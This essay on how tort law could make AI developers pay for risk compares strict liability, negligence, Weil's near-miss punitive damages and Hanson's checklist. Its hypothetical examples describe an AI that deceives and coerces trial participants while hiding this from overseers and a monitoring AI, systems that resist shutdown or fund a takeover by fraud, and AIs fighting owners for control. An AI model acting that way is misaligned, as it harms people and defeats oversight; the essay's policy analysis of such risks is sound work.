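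The reversal happens only if harm to third parties is large enough compared with harm to customers. Third parties must bear more than half of the total harm if it rises with the square of output, and more than two-thirds if it rises with the cube. The reversal is therefore less likely when harm rises more steeply.

Friehe and colleagues illustrate the argument with an example in which outsiders bear three-quarters of the harm. Solving it gives these results, where the negligence standard equals the care a strictly liable firm would take:

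| Rule | Output | Care | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 6.25 | 1.58 | 27.3 |
| Negligence | 4.00 | 1.38 | 24.0 |
| No liability | 3.95 | 1.19 | 23.4 |
| Strict liability | 3.58 | 1.38 | 22.6 |

Negligence is better because the firm takes the same care as under strict liability and produces more. But third parties are worse off, because they bear about 3.2 of harm without compensation. Under strict liability, they would suffer about 2.5 and the firm would compensate them for all of it.

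This exception to the case for strict liability depends on output being too low. In the earlier example, where the firm collected the whole benefit of each use, freeing it from liability doubled its output and destroyed all the activity's value. Three companies have most of the foundation model market, which suggests some market power, though they can still compete hard enough to push prices down. The economic model also assumes that the firm can pay and that harm follows a smooth curve. Extra output looks much less attractive if it might take the firm past a threshold.

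A government worried about monopoly could also deal with it directly, by encouraging competition or subsidising output, and keep strict liability for the harm.

### Mistakes about the standard of care

The analysis so far assumes that courts know how much care to require and how much a firm took. In practice they make mistakes about both, and these mistakes matter because, under negligence, a firm's liability jumps as soon as its care falls below the required standard.

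In the example from the first section, an accident costs 100 and moderate care is best for society. Now suppose the firm is unsure how a court will judge it. The table compares a court that is uncertain only about firms whose care is close to the standard with one that can hardly tell careful firms from careless ones.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Expected loss | Chance of liability after an accident, fairly accurate court | Firm's expected cost | Chance of liability after an accident, inaccurate court | Firm's expected cost |
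|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 40% | 7 | 25% | 5.5 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 5% | 6.4 | 20% | 7.6 |

With the fairly accurate court, the firm takes too much care, because high care costs it another 3 but greatly reduces its chance of being found negligent. With the inaccurate court, the firm takes no care because care makes little difference to the verdict.

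In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that wrongly paying for some accidents does not by itself make a firm too careful. A strictly liable firm pays for every accident and still chooses moderate care. The chance to escape liability by taking extra care is what distorts a firm's decision.

Weil thinks too little care is a serious danger. In his example, a precaution that costs $900 would prevent a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury, which is an expected harm of $1,000. The injurer will take the precaution only if a court is more than 90% likely to impose liability for omitting it. In such a close case, courts with rough estimates of burden and risk will often be less likely than that to impose liability.

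Under negligence, a developer owes full damages if it is found careless and nothing if it is not, so large jumps in harm raise the stakes of that finding. If a developer that can pay faces damages of $51.5 billion, reducing the chance of a negligence finding by one percentage point is worth $515 million after the accident. That sum could pay for a lot of safety work, but it could also pay for paperwork that only looks like safety work to a jury.

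Courts can also judge only the precautions they know about. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction company with an old crane. Under negligence, the company may keep the crane, because a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, it will replace the crane if that costs less than the expected accidents, even if no judge would have considered that precaution.

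When harm may jump past a threshold, the most valuable precaution may be finding out where the threshold is. Negligence can discourage developers from doing this, because investigating a risk creates a record that plaintiffs can use. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or adopt strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, a developer has less reason to avoid investigating, because not knowing about a risk would not reduce the damages it owes.

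*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls for government institutions or neutral experts to investigate the risks. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and Ramakrishnan considers it "in certain respects perverse" to govern them only through liability after the fact.

### Weil's other objections to the Hand formula

Even a court that applied the Hand formula perfectly would leave some harm with the victims. Weil argues that this acts as a subsidy for risky activities. Courts don't ask whether a driver should have stayed at home or a dog owner should have done without the dog. They could in principle, but they would have trouble putting a value on the trip or the dog.

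Negligence can also lead to too little activity, as Weil shows with an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel. A factory can make a profit of $1,000 and cause $110 of harm, or expand, make $1,100 and cause $130 of harm. A taller smokestack costing $120 would prevent all the harm at either size. The small factory is not negligent without the smokestack, because the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent. The large factory would be negligent without it, and buying it would reduce the profit to $980, so the owner does not expand.

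Society would be better off with the large factory and the smokestack, worth $980, than with the small factory, worth $890 after subtracting the harm. A strictly liable owner would compare those two figures and expand. Like a factory owner under negligence, an AI developer might keep a useful product just below the size at which a court would expect an expensive safeguard.

Weil's most original objection concerns what he calls the mode of an activity, such as whether a person who has to cross town cycles, drives a small car or drives a large SUV. The SUV driver may have to take somewhat more care, but that doesn't necessarily account for all the extra danger to pedestrians.

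Whether strict liability or negligence is better depends on how quickly precautions reduce the risk. If every extra $100 removes 1% of the remaining risk, the Hand formula leaves about $10,000 of expected harm whether the possible injury is $20,000 or $50,000. If precautions lose their effect faster, more dangerous choices leave more harm. In one of Weil's calculations, the required precautions rise from $100 to $1,000 as the possible injury rises from $341 to $6,795. The harm left with victims rises from $241 to $2,049, so under negligence the injurer bears only about a third of the additional cost of the more dangerous choice.

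AI developers make many choices of this kind. For example, an agent that drafts payments for an employee to approve and one that sends them itself are different modes. A court might require better testing of the second agent without asking whether the first would have been good enough. If many agents sending payments could together stop a payment system, the choice between the two modes could affect losses more than the quality of testing.

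### The case for negligence

Defenders of negligence reply that victims also choose how much to engage in an activity. Strict liability gives drivers a reason to drive less, but pedestrians who will be compensated have no reason to walk less. A defence of contributory negligence makes pedestrians take care, but it doesn't give them a reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss.

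This objection is stronger than usual when harm has a threshold, because the victims' choices can determine where the threshold is. If every bank relies on one AI provider and expects full compensation for an outage, no bank has much reason to pay for a backup. Their shared dependence could then turn a small fault into a large one. But banks often buy from the provider or from its customers and can bargain over backups in a contract, while people whose wages don't arrive have no such contract to bargain over.

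Weil accepts part of the objection. He would keep negligence for harm to customers and employees who agree to a transaction. For harm to third parties where nobody was negligent, he proposes dividing the loss according to how much each side contributed to the risk. A driver who hits a pedestrian in a city crosswalk would pay a larger share than one who hits a pedestrian on the shoulder of a highway. This gives both sides some reason to limit their activity, but juries would have to make another difficult judgement.

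Negligence may save some legal costs, since nobody has much reason to sue over a plainly careful firm's accident. But close cases require a costly argument about care, which strict liability avoids, as Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). (Another case for negligence, from risk-averse firms facing correlated harms, belongs with the discussion of risk aversion.)

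The most politically important objection to liability is that it could slow innovation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry "to a dramatic halt". In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) reports Kevin Frazier's related argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back smaller developers in particular.

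Van der Merwe and colleagues give a sound economic reason to worry that liability could stop AI projects that are good for society. Developers don't collect all the benefits of their work, so they may drop such projects if they have to pay for all the harm. Strict liability is more likely to cause this than negligence is.

Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Excusing firms from paying damages is a badly aimed subsidy, because it is worth most to the firms that do the most harm. A direct subsidy can go to the kinds of AI that benefit other people. If developers can make their systems much safer without losing much of their usefulness, strict liability will mostly lead them to make those systems safer.

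In the earlier example with cumulative harm, suppose each use brings 20 of benefit to people who don't pay for it. The best number of uses rises from 50 to 60, but strict liability still leads to 50 and negligence to 100. Strict liability with a subsidy of 20 per use leads to 60. Without the subsidy, negligence comes closer than strict liability to the best number only if the unpaid benefit is more than 50 per use, half of what the most valuable use is worth to the firm.

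Some AI research may well pass that test, but a chatbot that writes advertisements probably doesn't. Weil's answer also requires the legislature to pay the subsidy. A country that adopted his liability rule without the subsidy would discourage some valuable work.

Several scholars would limit strict liability to particular kinds of AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects it as a rule for all AI harms. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favours a federal no-fault compensation scheme for some systems, modelled on workers' compensation, but would leave financial and legal AI largely to existing duties. A scheme designed around physical injuries might not cover the harm if AI caused a payment system to stop.

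The definition of strict liability matters too. If the law treats every failure of a safety filter as a defect, a developer that adds one may be worse off than without one. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a perfection tax. He would avoid it by asking whether the product was more dangerous than properly warned consumers expected. A rule that covered all harm from the system, whether or not it has a filter, would also avoid the tax, and unlike a test based on consumer expectations, it would protect strangers who never saw a warning.

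### Is AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

American courts could apply strict liability to AI without a new statute if they classified its development or use as abnormally dangerous. Shavell describes the test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

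The first condition is easier to meet if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system reliably safe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could apply the doctrine to training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. A plaintiff would still have to show that a large risk remained despite reasonable care, and the defence could point out that AI accidents so far have been mild. The condition also requires a risk of "physical harm", but most of the loss from a stopped payment system would be purely economic.

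It is unclear whether developing frontier models meets the second condition. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the activity looks uncommon because only a few companies do it. But the Restatement also treats an activity as common if one company carries it out and its effects reach the whole community, as with a gas company that has pipes under every street. A widely used AI model seems similar. Some courts have counted operating a dam, spraying pesticides and transporting hazardous substances as common, although others have disagreed about some of these.

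A developer could also argue that it has sold the dangerous thing to someone else. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually decline to apply this kind of strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That argument seems stronger for a model whose files anyone can download than for one that runs on the developer's own computers.

Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon before imposing strict liability. He argues that if strict liability makes sense for the only person in town who does something dangerous, it also makes sense for each of a thousand people who do it. He found no other country with such a requirement, and traces it to the advisers who wrote the first Restatement in 1938. In France, the leading case on strict liability for things under a person's control involved a delivery truck.

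Shavell's objection is stronger when each use adds more harm than the last. The American rule could then apply strict liability to an AI system while few people use it, and switch to negligence as the system becomes more common and more dangerous. A state legislature could prevent this by naming the AI activities that are subject to strict liability however common they become. Weil would add near-miss damages for catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for.

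## How can a developer be made to answer for damage it could never pay?

No court can collect $1 trillion from a developer that has $20 billion, so the law has to make the developer pay before the catastrophe happens. Weil's near-miss damages would do this by adding the cost of the risked catastrophe to the damages for a smaller harm. They can give a developer the right incentive if smaller harms are fairly likely and the developer can afford the enlarged awards. The US Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would probably rule out awards of the necessary size.

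### Losses beyond a firm's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause an accident costing $100,000. He can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of damage gives him no further reason to be careful. A company can be in the same position. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

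Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in assets and deploys a system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $40 million. It would not pay $50 million for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion of expected harm.

Some safeguards are worth nothing to the developer. An emergency shutdown might stop a failure before it crosses a threshold, reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion. That would cut the expected harm by $1.8 billion, but the developer would go bankrupt either way.

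Limited assets can also make a more dangerous design cheaper for the developer. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets is choosing between two agents. The first fails more often, with a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The second has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second. Because its assets cap what it can pay, the developer expects to pay $1 billion for the first and only $200 million for the second, so liability pushes it towards the design with ten times the expected harm.

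Weil describes a more extreme gamble in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The gamble is bad for the world, but a company with $20 billion in assets would count its own expected loss as $20,000.

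One reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* replied that the prospect of bankruptcy would be enough to deter a developer, even if its assets did not cover the loss. This is reasonable when bankruptcy is likely. When the chance is 0.2%, a company that considers only money and probabilities will treat bankruptcy as an expected loss of $40 million.

### Partial remedies

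A negligence rule makes the problem somewhat milder. Under strict liability, a precaution only lowers the chance that the developer will have to pay, while under negligence it can remove the developer's liability entirely. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of the $1 trillion loss, from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save the developer $20 million under strict liability and $40 million under negligence. A precaution costing $30 million would therefore be worthwhile for the developer only under negligence.

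This advantage over strict liability is real but small compared with the $1 billion society would gain from the precaution. If the precaution cost $100 million, the developer would take it only if it had assets of at least $100 billion under strict liability, or $50 billion under negligence.

Shavell lists several other remedies, including letting courts reach the assets of a parent company or of shareholders. If the developer belonged to a parent with $1 trillion and the court could take all of it, the expected bill would rise to the full $2 billion. Few developers have such a parent, and one that does could put its riskiest work in a separate company to protect the rest. Making several firms answer for the same harm would have a limited effect. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that it would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

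The law could also require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. His earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay the $100,000. Requiring AI developers to hold $1 trillion would exclude almost all of them, including one willing to pay $2 billion for the risk it creates. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer developers, provided that insurers will cover the loss.

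Criminal penalties can deter managers when the company has too few assets for liability to deter them, although imprisonment also burdens society. Safety regulation can require a precaution directly if the regulator knows which one to require. Like a negligence rule, regulation doesn't make the firm pay for the risk that remains, so the firm may still do too much of the dangerous activity.

### A laboratory test

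In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues tested how people invested in safety when they could not fully compensate a victim. At the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena, Germany, 180 students earned 40 units of experimental money by adding numbers. In each of five rounds, a student could pay 1 unit to reduce the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would wipe out all of another student's money, which was 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. The student who caused the accident could repay 30 units in full but not 50.

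Students who could not repay the whole loss paid for safety about as often as those who could. Under strict liability, they paid 68% of the time when they could cover the loss and 64% when they could not. Under negligence, the figures were 69% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The theory predicted no difference between the two students, so the experiment does not show that the judgment-proof problem matters little in practice. Under strict liability, a student could pay 1 unit to cut the risk by four percentage points. This saves an expected 1.2 units for a student who would owe 30, and 1.4 to 1.6 units for one who would lose the 35 to 40 units still in hand, so both should invest. A student should stop investing only with less than 25 units, and none ever had so little.

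The students who couldn't pay in full could still cover at least 70% of the loss, while the hypothetical AI developer can cover only 2%. A student with 1 unit facing a loss of 50 would save an expected 0.04 units by investing, which is less than the price of 1. The experiment never put anyone in that position, so it is no reason to doubt that a firm that could pay only a small fraction of the damage would neglect safety.

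Two other results contradicted the theory. Students paid for safety about half the time when there was no liability, although the theory predicted they never would. It also predicted they would always pay when there was liability, but they did so 66% of the time under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Angelova and colleagues suggest that some students cared about the person who would lose money. Students who described themselves as more selfish invested less in safety without liability, but not with it.

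Some AI developers may likewise spend more on safety than their expected liability would justify. But the students were playing for a few euros, and a company's board answers to investors. People also passed up a precaution that was in their own financial interest about a third of the time, which is discouraging for anyone designing damages.

### Charging for the risk at a near miss

Weil separates losses that a firm could pay from those that would bankrupt it or stop the courts from working. Compensatory damages can cover the smaller losses, and near-miss damages are meant for the larger ones.

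In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers and from a second AI system monitoring it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill and they sue. The system's conduct shows that it will pursue a goal by forbidden means, and whoever deployed it probably could not have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

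Suppose an AI system harms 100 people and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims as punitive damages of $20 million each. The developer owes $2.01 billion in total, which it can pay if it has $20 billion.

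Weil's general formula for the punitive damages that one victim receives is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

- **S** is the victim's punitive damages.
- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for.
- **CP** is the victim's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total payable harm that the conduct was expected to cause.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
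- **EA** is the average of the same measure across all the payable harms.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million. If all the injuries are equally good signs of the larger danger, EP/EA is 1 and each victim receives $20 million.

The last fraction matters when some injuries are better signs than others. Suppose the system's deception harmed 50 participants (EP of 1) and an ordinary software error gave the other 50 a wrong dose (EP of 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived participant would receive about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each wrongly dosed participant about $6.7 million. The total would still be $2 billion.

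The jury must estimate N as a reasonable developer would have when deciding to train or deploy the system. Once the system has failed in a limited way, that particular failure has no chance of becoming a catastrophe, but this does not make the original decision safe. In an AXRP interview, Weil advises that jurors may treat the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but should not give it too much weight.

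Tests of the AI system could help experts estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, how likely the system is to be capable of taking it and how likely a capable system would be to do so. If those chances are 1% and 20%, the combined chance is 0.2%. Adding up the combined chances for all the routes would give a minimum, because experts may have missed some routes.

### How large must the award be?

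The $2 billion award in the clinical-trial example is the right size only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the trial instead had a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion.

Weil's formula gives the same answer if CT is the payable harm expected in advance. A 10% chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million, so each victim receives $200 million and all 100 receive $20 billion. If a jury instead set CT to the $10 million of harm that actually happened, it would award a tenth as much, or $2 billion in total.

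The $20 billion award would also take everything the developer has, leaving nothing for the $10 million in compensatory damages. If near misses are any less likely than 10%, the developer is judgment-proof against the near-miss award too.

| Chance of a near miss that leads to an award | Award needed | Expected payment by a developer with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
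| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $20 million |

The chance in the left-hand column is lower than the chance of a harmful accident, because victims also have to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and win in court. The award can work as intended only if this chance is at least as large as the expected catastrophic harm divided by the developer's assets, here $2 billion divided by $20 billion, or 10%.

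Near-miss damages can still help when that condition fails. If the near miss has a 1% chance of happening, they raise the developer's expected liability by $200 million, from about $40 million. But the extra payment no longer depends on the size of the catastrophic risk. If the developer halved that risk, the proper award would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion, and the developer would still lose all of its $20 billion. Near-miss damages would therefore give it a strong reason to prevent the near miss but hardly any added reason to prevent the catastrophe.

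### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, acquires different values and escapes human control. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, and he wants a rule that would bring large benefits if the danger is real and have few drawbacks if it is not.

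His formula is

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where D is the total damages and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M, a sum greater than zero, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N has a different meaning from Weil's N. It is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
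- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 3. With no conditions met, the owner owes $11 million. Each condition met triples that sum, so the owner owes $891 million if four are met and about $72 billion if all eight are. Because of M, the owner owes a large sum for a very alarming failure even if it did little damage. If the victims had lost only $10,000, the owner would still owe about $82 million with four conditions met.

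Hanson would apply strict liability because nobody yet knows how much care is enough. He would also require owners to show that they could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, commented that he could see such a rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

### What each formula asks of a jury

Under Hanson's formula, a jury measures the victims' loss, as juries already do, and answers eight yes-or-no questions. Weil's formula requires the jury to estimate the probability and severity of a catastrophe that did not happen, the expected smaller harms, and how much the same precautions would reduce both.

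Weil objects in AXRP's interview that many of Hanson's conditions are matters of degree, and that counting them all equally seems arbitrary. The clinical-trial system was certainly deceptive, but lawyers could argue at length about whether it had a "wide scope of tasks". A dispute over a single condition can change the bill sharply. If the jury has already found four conditions and decides that this one applies too, the bill triples from $891 million to $2.67 billion.

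The formulas also respond differently to luck. Suppose the trial had injured ten people instead of 100 but had revealed the same danger.

| | Weil's formula | Hanson's formula, four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 victims, $10 million of harm | $2 billion in punitive damages | $891 million in total |
| 10 victims, $1 million of harm | $2 billion in punitive damages | $162 million in total |
| Jury estimates the catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
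| Developer benefits from reducing the catastrophic risk alone | Yes, while it can pay | Only if fewer conditions are met |

Weil's formula is better aimed, because the number of people who happened to join the trial tells a jury little about what the system might have done elsewhere. It is also much easier to get wrong. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the punitive damages are either $2 billion or $20 million. (How courts should handle such disagreement is a large subject of its own.)

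Any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and a regulator has to make one earlier than a jury does, before the system's failure has provided any evidence. This is Weil's reply to the complaint that juries cannot estimate such risks, and it is a good one. He also argues that juries don't need to be precise as long as their errors average out.

The errors won't average out, however, if the largest awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $20 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $39 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion would go bankrupt under the larger award and pay only $20 billion of it. It would therefore pay $10.5 billion on average.

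In AXRP's interview, Daniel Filan suggests a possible compromise, a checklist that approximates Weil's formula and leaves little to the jury's discretion. Weil agrees that it would be valuable but does not think anybody can write one yet. If someone did, a legislature could put it in a statute, but judges would be unlikely to impose it on juries on their own initiative.

### If no warning comes

Weil concedes that if developers and their insurers are confident that no near miss will occur, they may rationally take far too much risk.

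Hanson gives a reason to expect many more near misses than catastrophes. In his scenario, a system has to hide its plans, escape its owner's control and be capable enough to cause enormous damage, and a failure at any stage would be a near miss. If each stage had an independent 50% chance of success, only one attempt in eight would succeed at all three. But the stages are probably not independent. A system clever enough to hide its plans may also be clever enough to do the rest, which would make near misses rarer than in this calculation.

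Weil adds in the interview that some dangerous systems may be short-sighted. Getting caught doesn't defeat the clinical-trial system's goal once it has its results. Another might defraud people online to pay for an attempted takeover, but be shut down halfway through. Both cases leave injured people who can sue.

Whether victims come forward before a catastrophe depends on the shape of the harm function. In the earlier payment-system example, harm has a threshold at 1,000 firms, but a fault that hits 900 firms still causes $900 million of direct damage, so there are plenty of plaintiffs. By contrast, a system might behave perfectly until it controls enough computers to resist a shutdown, and then cause a catastrophe. Its harm function is a true step, with no harm below the threshold, so no victim will come forward before the catastrophe.

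The rule could work even if courts never award near-miss damages. If a statute announced it in advance, developers might take enough care to prevent near misses altogether. Weil says this requires developers to expect a high chance of a near miss if they are careless. He agrees with Filan that ten cases would be better than one, since some victims will not sue and juries will vary. Where harm would jump past the threshold with no chance of a near miss first, Weil would use other policies.

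### Fewer small harms, the same large risk

Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that bring lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million filter would reduce the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but leave the 0.2% chance of catastrophe unchanged. For society, the filter would be a waste of money, because it would prevent only an expected $900,000 of small harms.

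Weil designed his formula to remove the incentive to buy this filter. If near misses become a tenth as likely, CT also falls to a tenth and the award after a near miss becomes ten times as large, so expected punitive damages remain $2 billion. A developer could avoid them only with a filter that prevented every harm the developer could pay for.

This works as long as the developer can pay. But the award here would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion, and a developer with only $20 billion would lose the same amount either way. With the filter, its expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, so it would willingly spend $50 million on the filter. Near-miss damages are meant for developers whose assets are small compared with the risks they create, but those developers are also the most likely to profit from suppressing near misses.

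In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that punitive damages should therefore give a lot of weight to the link between the small harm and the large risk. His formula gives weight to that link only when comparing victims. If every small harm is an equally poor sign of the large risk, with an EP of 0.2, then EA is also 0.2 and the fraction is 1. Total punitive damages are then the same as if every small harm were a perfect sign.

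A court could multiply by EP alone. Developers would then have less reason to spend money suppressing small harms that have little to do with the catastrophe, but with an EP of 0.2, they would also pay for only a fifth of the catastrophic risk. No single multiplier can make the total large enough and also stop developers from focusing on the wrong harms.

Concealment is easier to deal with. A developer might try to pay a participant with $100,000 of medical costs that amount to keep quiet, but the participant will not accept it if they could win $20 million in court. Large awards also make victims and their lawyers look harder for the cause of an injury.

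### American limits on punitive damages

Under long-standing American law, a plaintiff can win punitive damages only by proving malice or recklessness. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and a developer can be strictly liable without having been careless at all. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages without that proof. He says this would demand much more of courts than strict liability for AI, and in an interview with AXRP he says people should not expect judges to adopt it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell had already argued, on economic grounds, that punitive damages should make up for cases where injurers escape paying, but courts did not follow them.

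Constitutional limits on the size of punitive damages are a further obstacle. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm refused to settle claims against a driver for his policy's $50,000 limit, told him that his assets were safe, and lost at trial. The driver and his wife then sued State Farm, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated the constitutional guarantee of due process.

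The Court declined to set a fixed limit but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. When compensatory damages are already substantial, the limit may be one to one. In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio would have to be 200 to one, or 2,000 to one if the near miss had only a 10% chance of happening. At nine to one, the victims' $10 million would support only $90 million in punitive damages. Given a 10% chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for creating $2 billion of expected harm.

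*State Farm* is also a problem for the reasoning behind near-miss damages. The Utah court had defended the $145 million award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. To an economist, this is a reason for a larger award, just as a 10% chance of a near miss is a reason to multiply the award by ten. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the couple's harm, and added that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

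An older U.S. Supreme Court case, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), is more encouraging. An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to press another company to accept lower royalties. The victim lost $19,000 in legal costs, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Court upheld the award. Three justices reasoned that the scheme could have cost the victim millions of dollars if it had succeeded.

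In *TXO v. Alliance*, a US Supreme Court plurality quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award $10 for the glasses and thousands of dollars to discourage him from doing it again. This is very close to Weil's idea of basing punitive damages on unrealised risks. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore seems too pessimistic when it says there is no precedent for his idea. But TXO, an oil company, intended the larger harm, unlike a developer whose trial system misbehaves.

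A later decision, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), makes the gunman example much less useful. A smoker's widow had won about $800,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Courts may still consider potential harm, but only potential harm to the plaintiff, as a commentary on JD Supra explains.

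A catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the plaintiffs. Suppose the $1 trillion consists of $100,000 losses to each of ten million people, including the 100 participants in the trial. The participants' share would be $10 million, and 0.2% of that is $20,000. A court that charged the developer only for the expected catastrophic harm to these plaintiffs would give them $200 each, not $20 million. The danger to everyone else might still help show that the developer's conduct was reprehensible, but the jury could not charge the developer for that danger directly.

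Weil proposes that states drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute. This would give developers fair warning of the awards they face, which is one of the Court's concerns. Large civil penalties for the same conduct would also help, since courts compare punitive damages with such penalties. In *State Farm*, the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine. But a state statute cannot override the Constitution, and fair warning does not resolve the Court's objections to high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages or to punishment for harm to people outside the case. Punitive damages were still part of Weil's framework when he spoke at Harvard in February 2026.

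### Windfalls

Each participant in the clinical trial would receive $20.1 million for an injury that cost $100,000. This seems unfair to other people with the same injury, and it might tempt a few people to volunteer for dangerous trials. Also, if the first plaintiffs collect all $20 billion that a developer has, someone the same system injures a month later will get nothing.

The extra money doesn't have to go to the plaintiffs, because the developer's incentive is the same whoever receives it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of it to an AI safety fund. In a note added to *Foom Liability* in June 2024, Hanson says he would pay it to "a much more diffuse recipient".

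Who receives the punitive damages affects victims' incentive to sue. If it costs $300,000 to prove that an AI system deceived the participants, nobody will sue alone for $100,000. Letting participants keep 5% of the punitive damages, or $1 million each, would make the lawsuit worthwhile and leave $1.9 billion for the fund. Paying the fund first could still leave too little to compensate later victims, so a statute should require compensatory claims to be paid before it.

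Even then, near-miss damages would do little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The $1.9 billion from one award would cover about 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, and the developer could add no more than its remaining assets. A fund could pay for such a loss only if it had first collected on hundreds of similar risks, which would make it a kind of industry pool.

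## Should liability follow the harm done or the dangerous conduct?

Liability for harm works well when the developer can pay for the loss and victims can trace the loss to the developer. When a sudden jump in harm would be too large for the developer to pay for, or might come without a smaller harm first, liability has to follow the dangerous conduct itself. American states have begun to impose this kind of liability for frontier AI, but their fines are far too small to make a developer bear the risk it creates.

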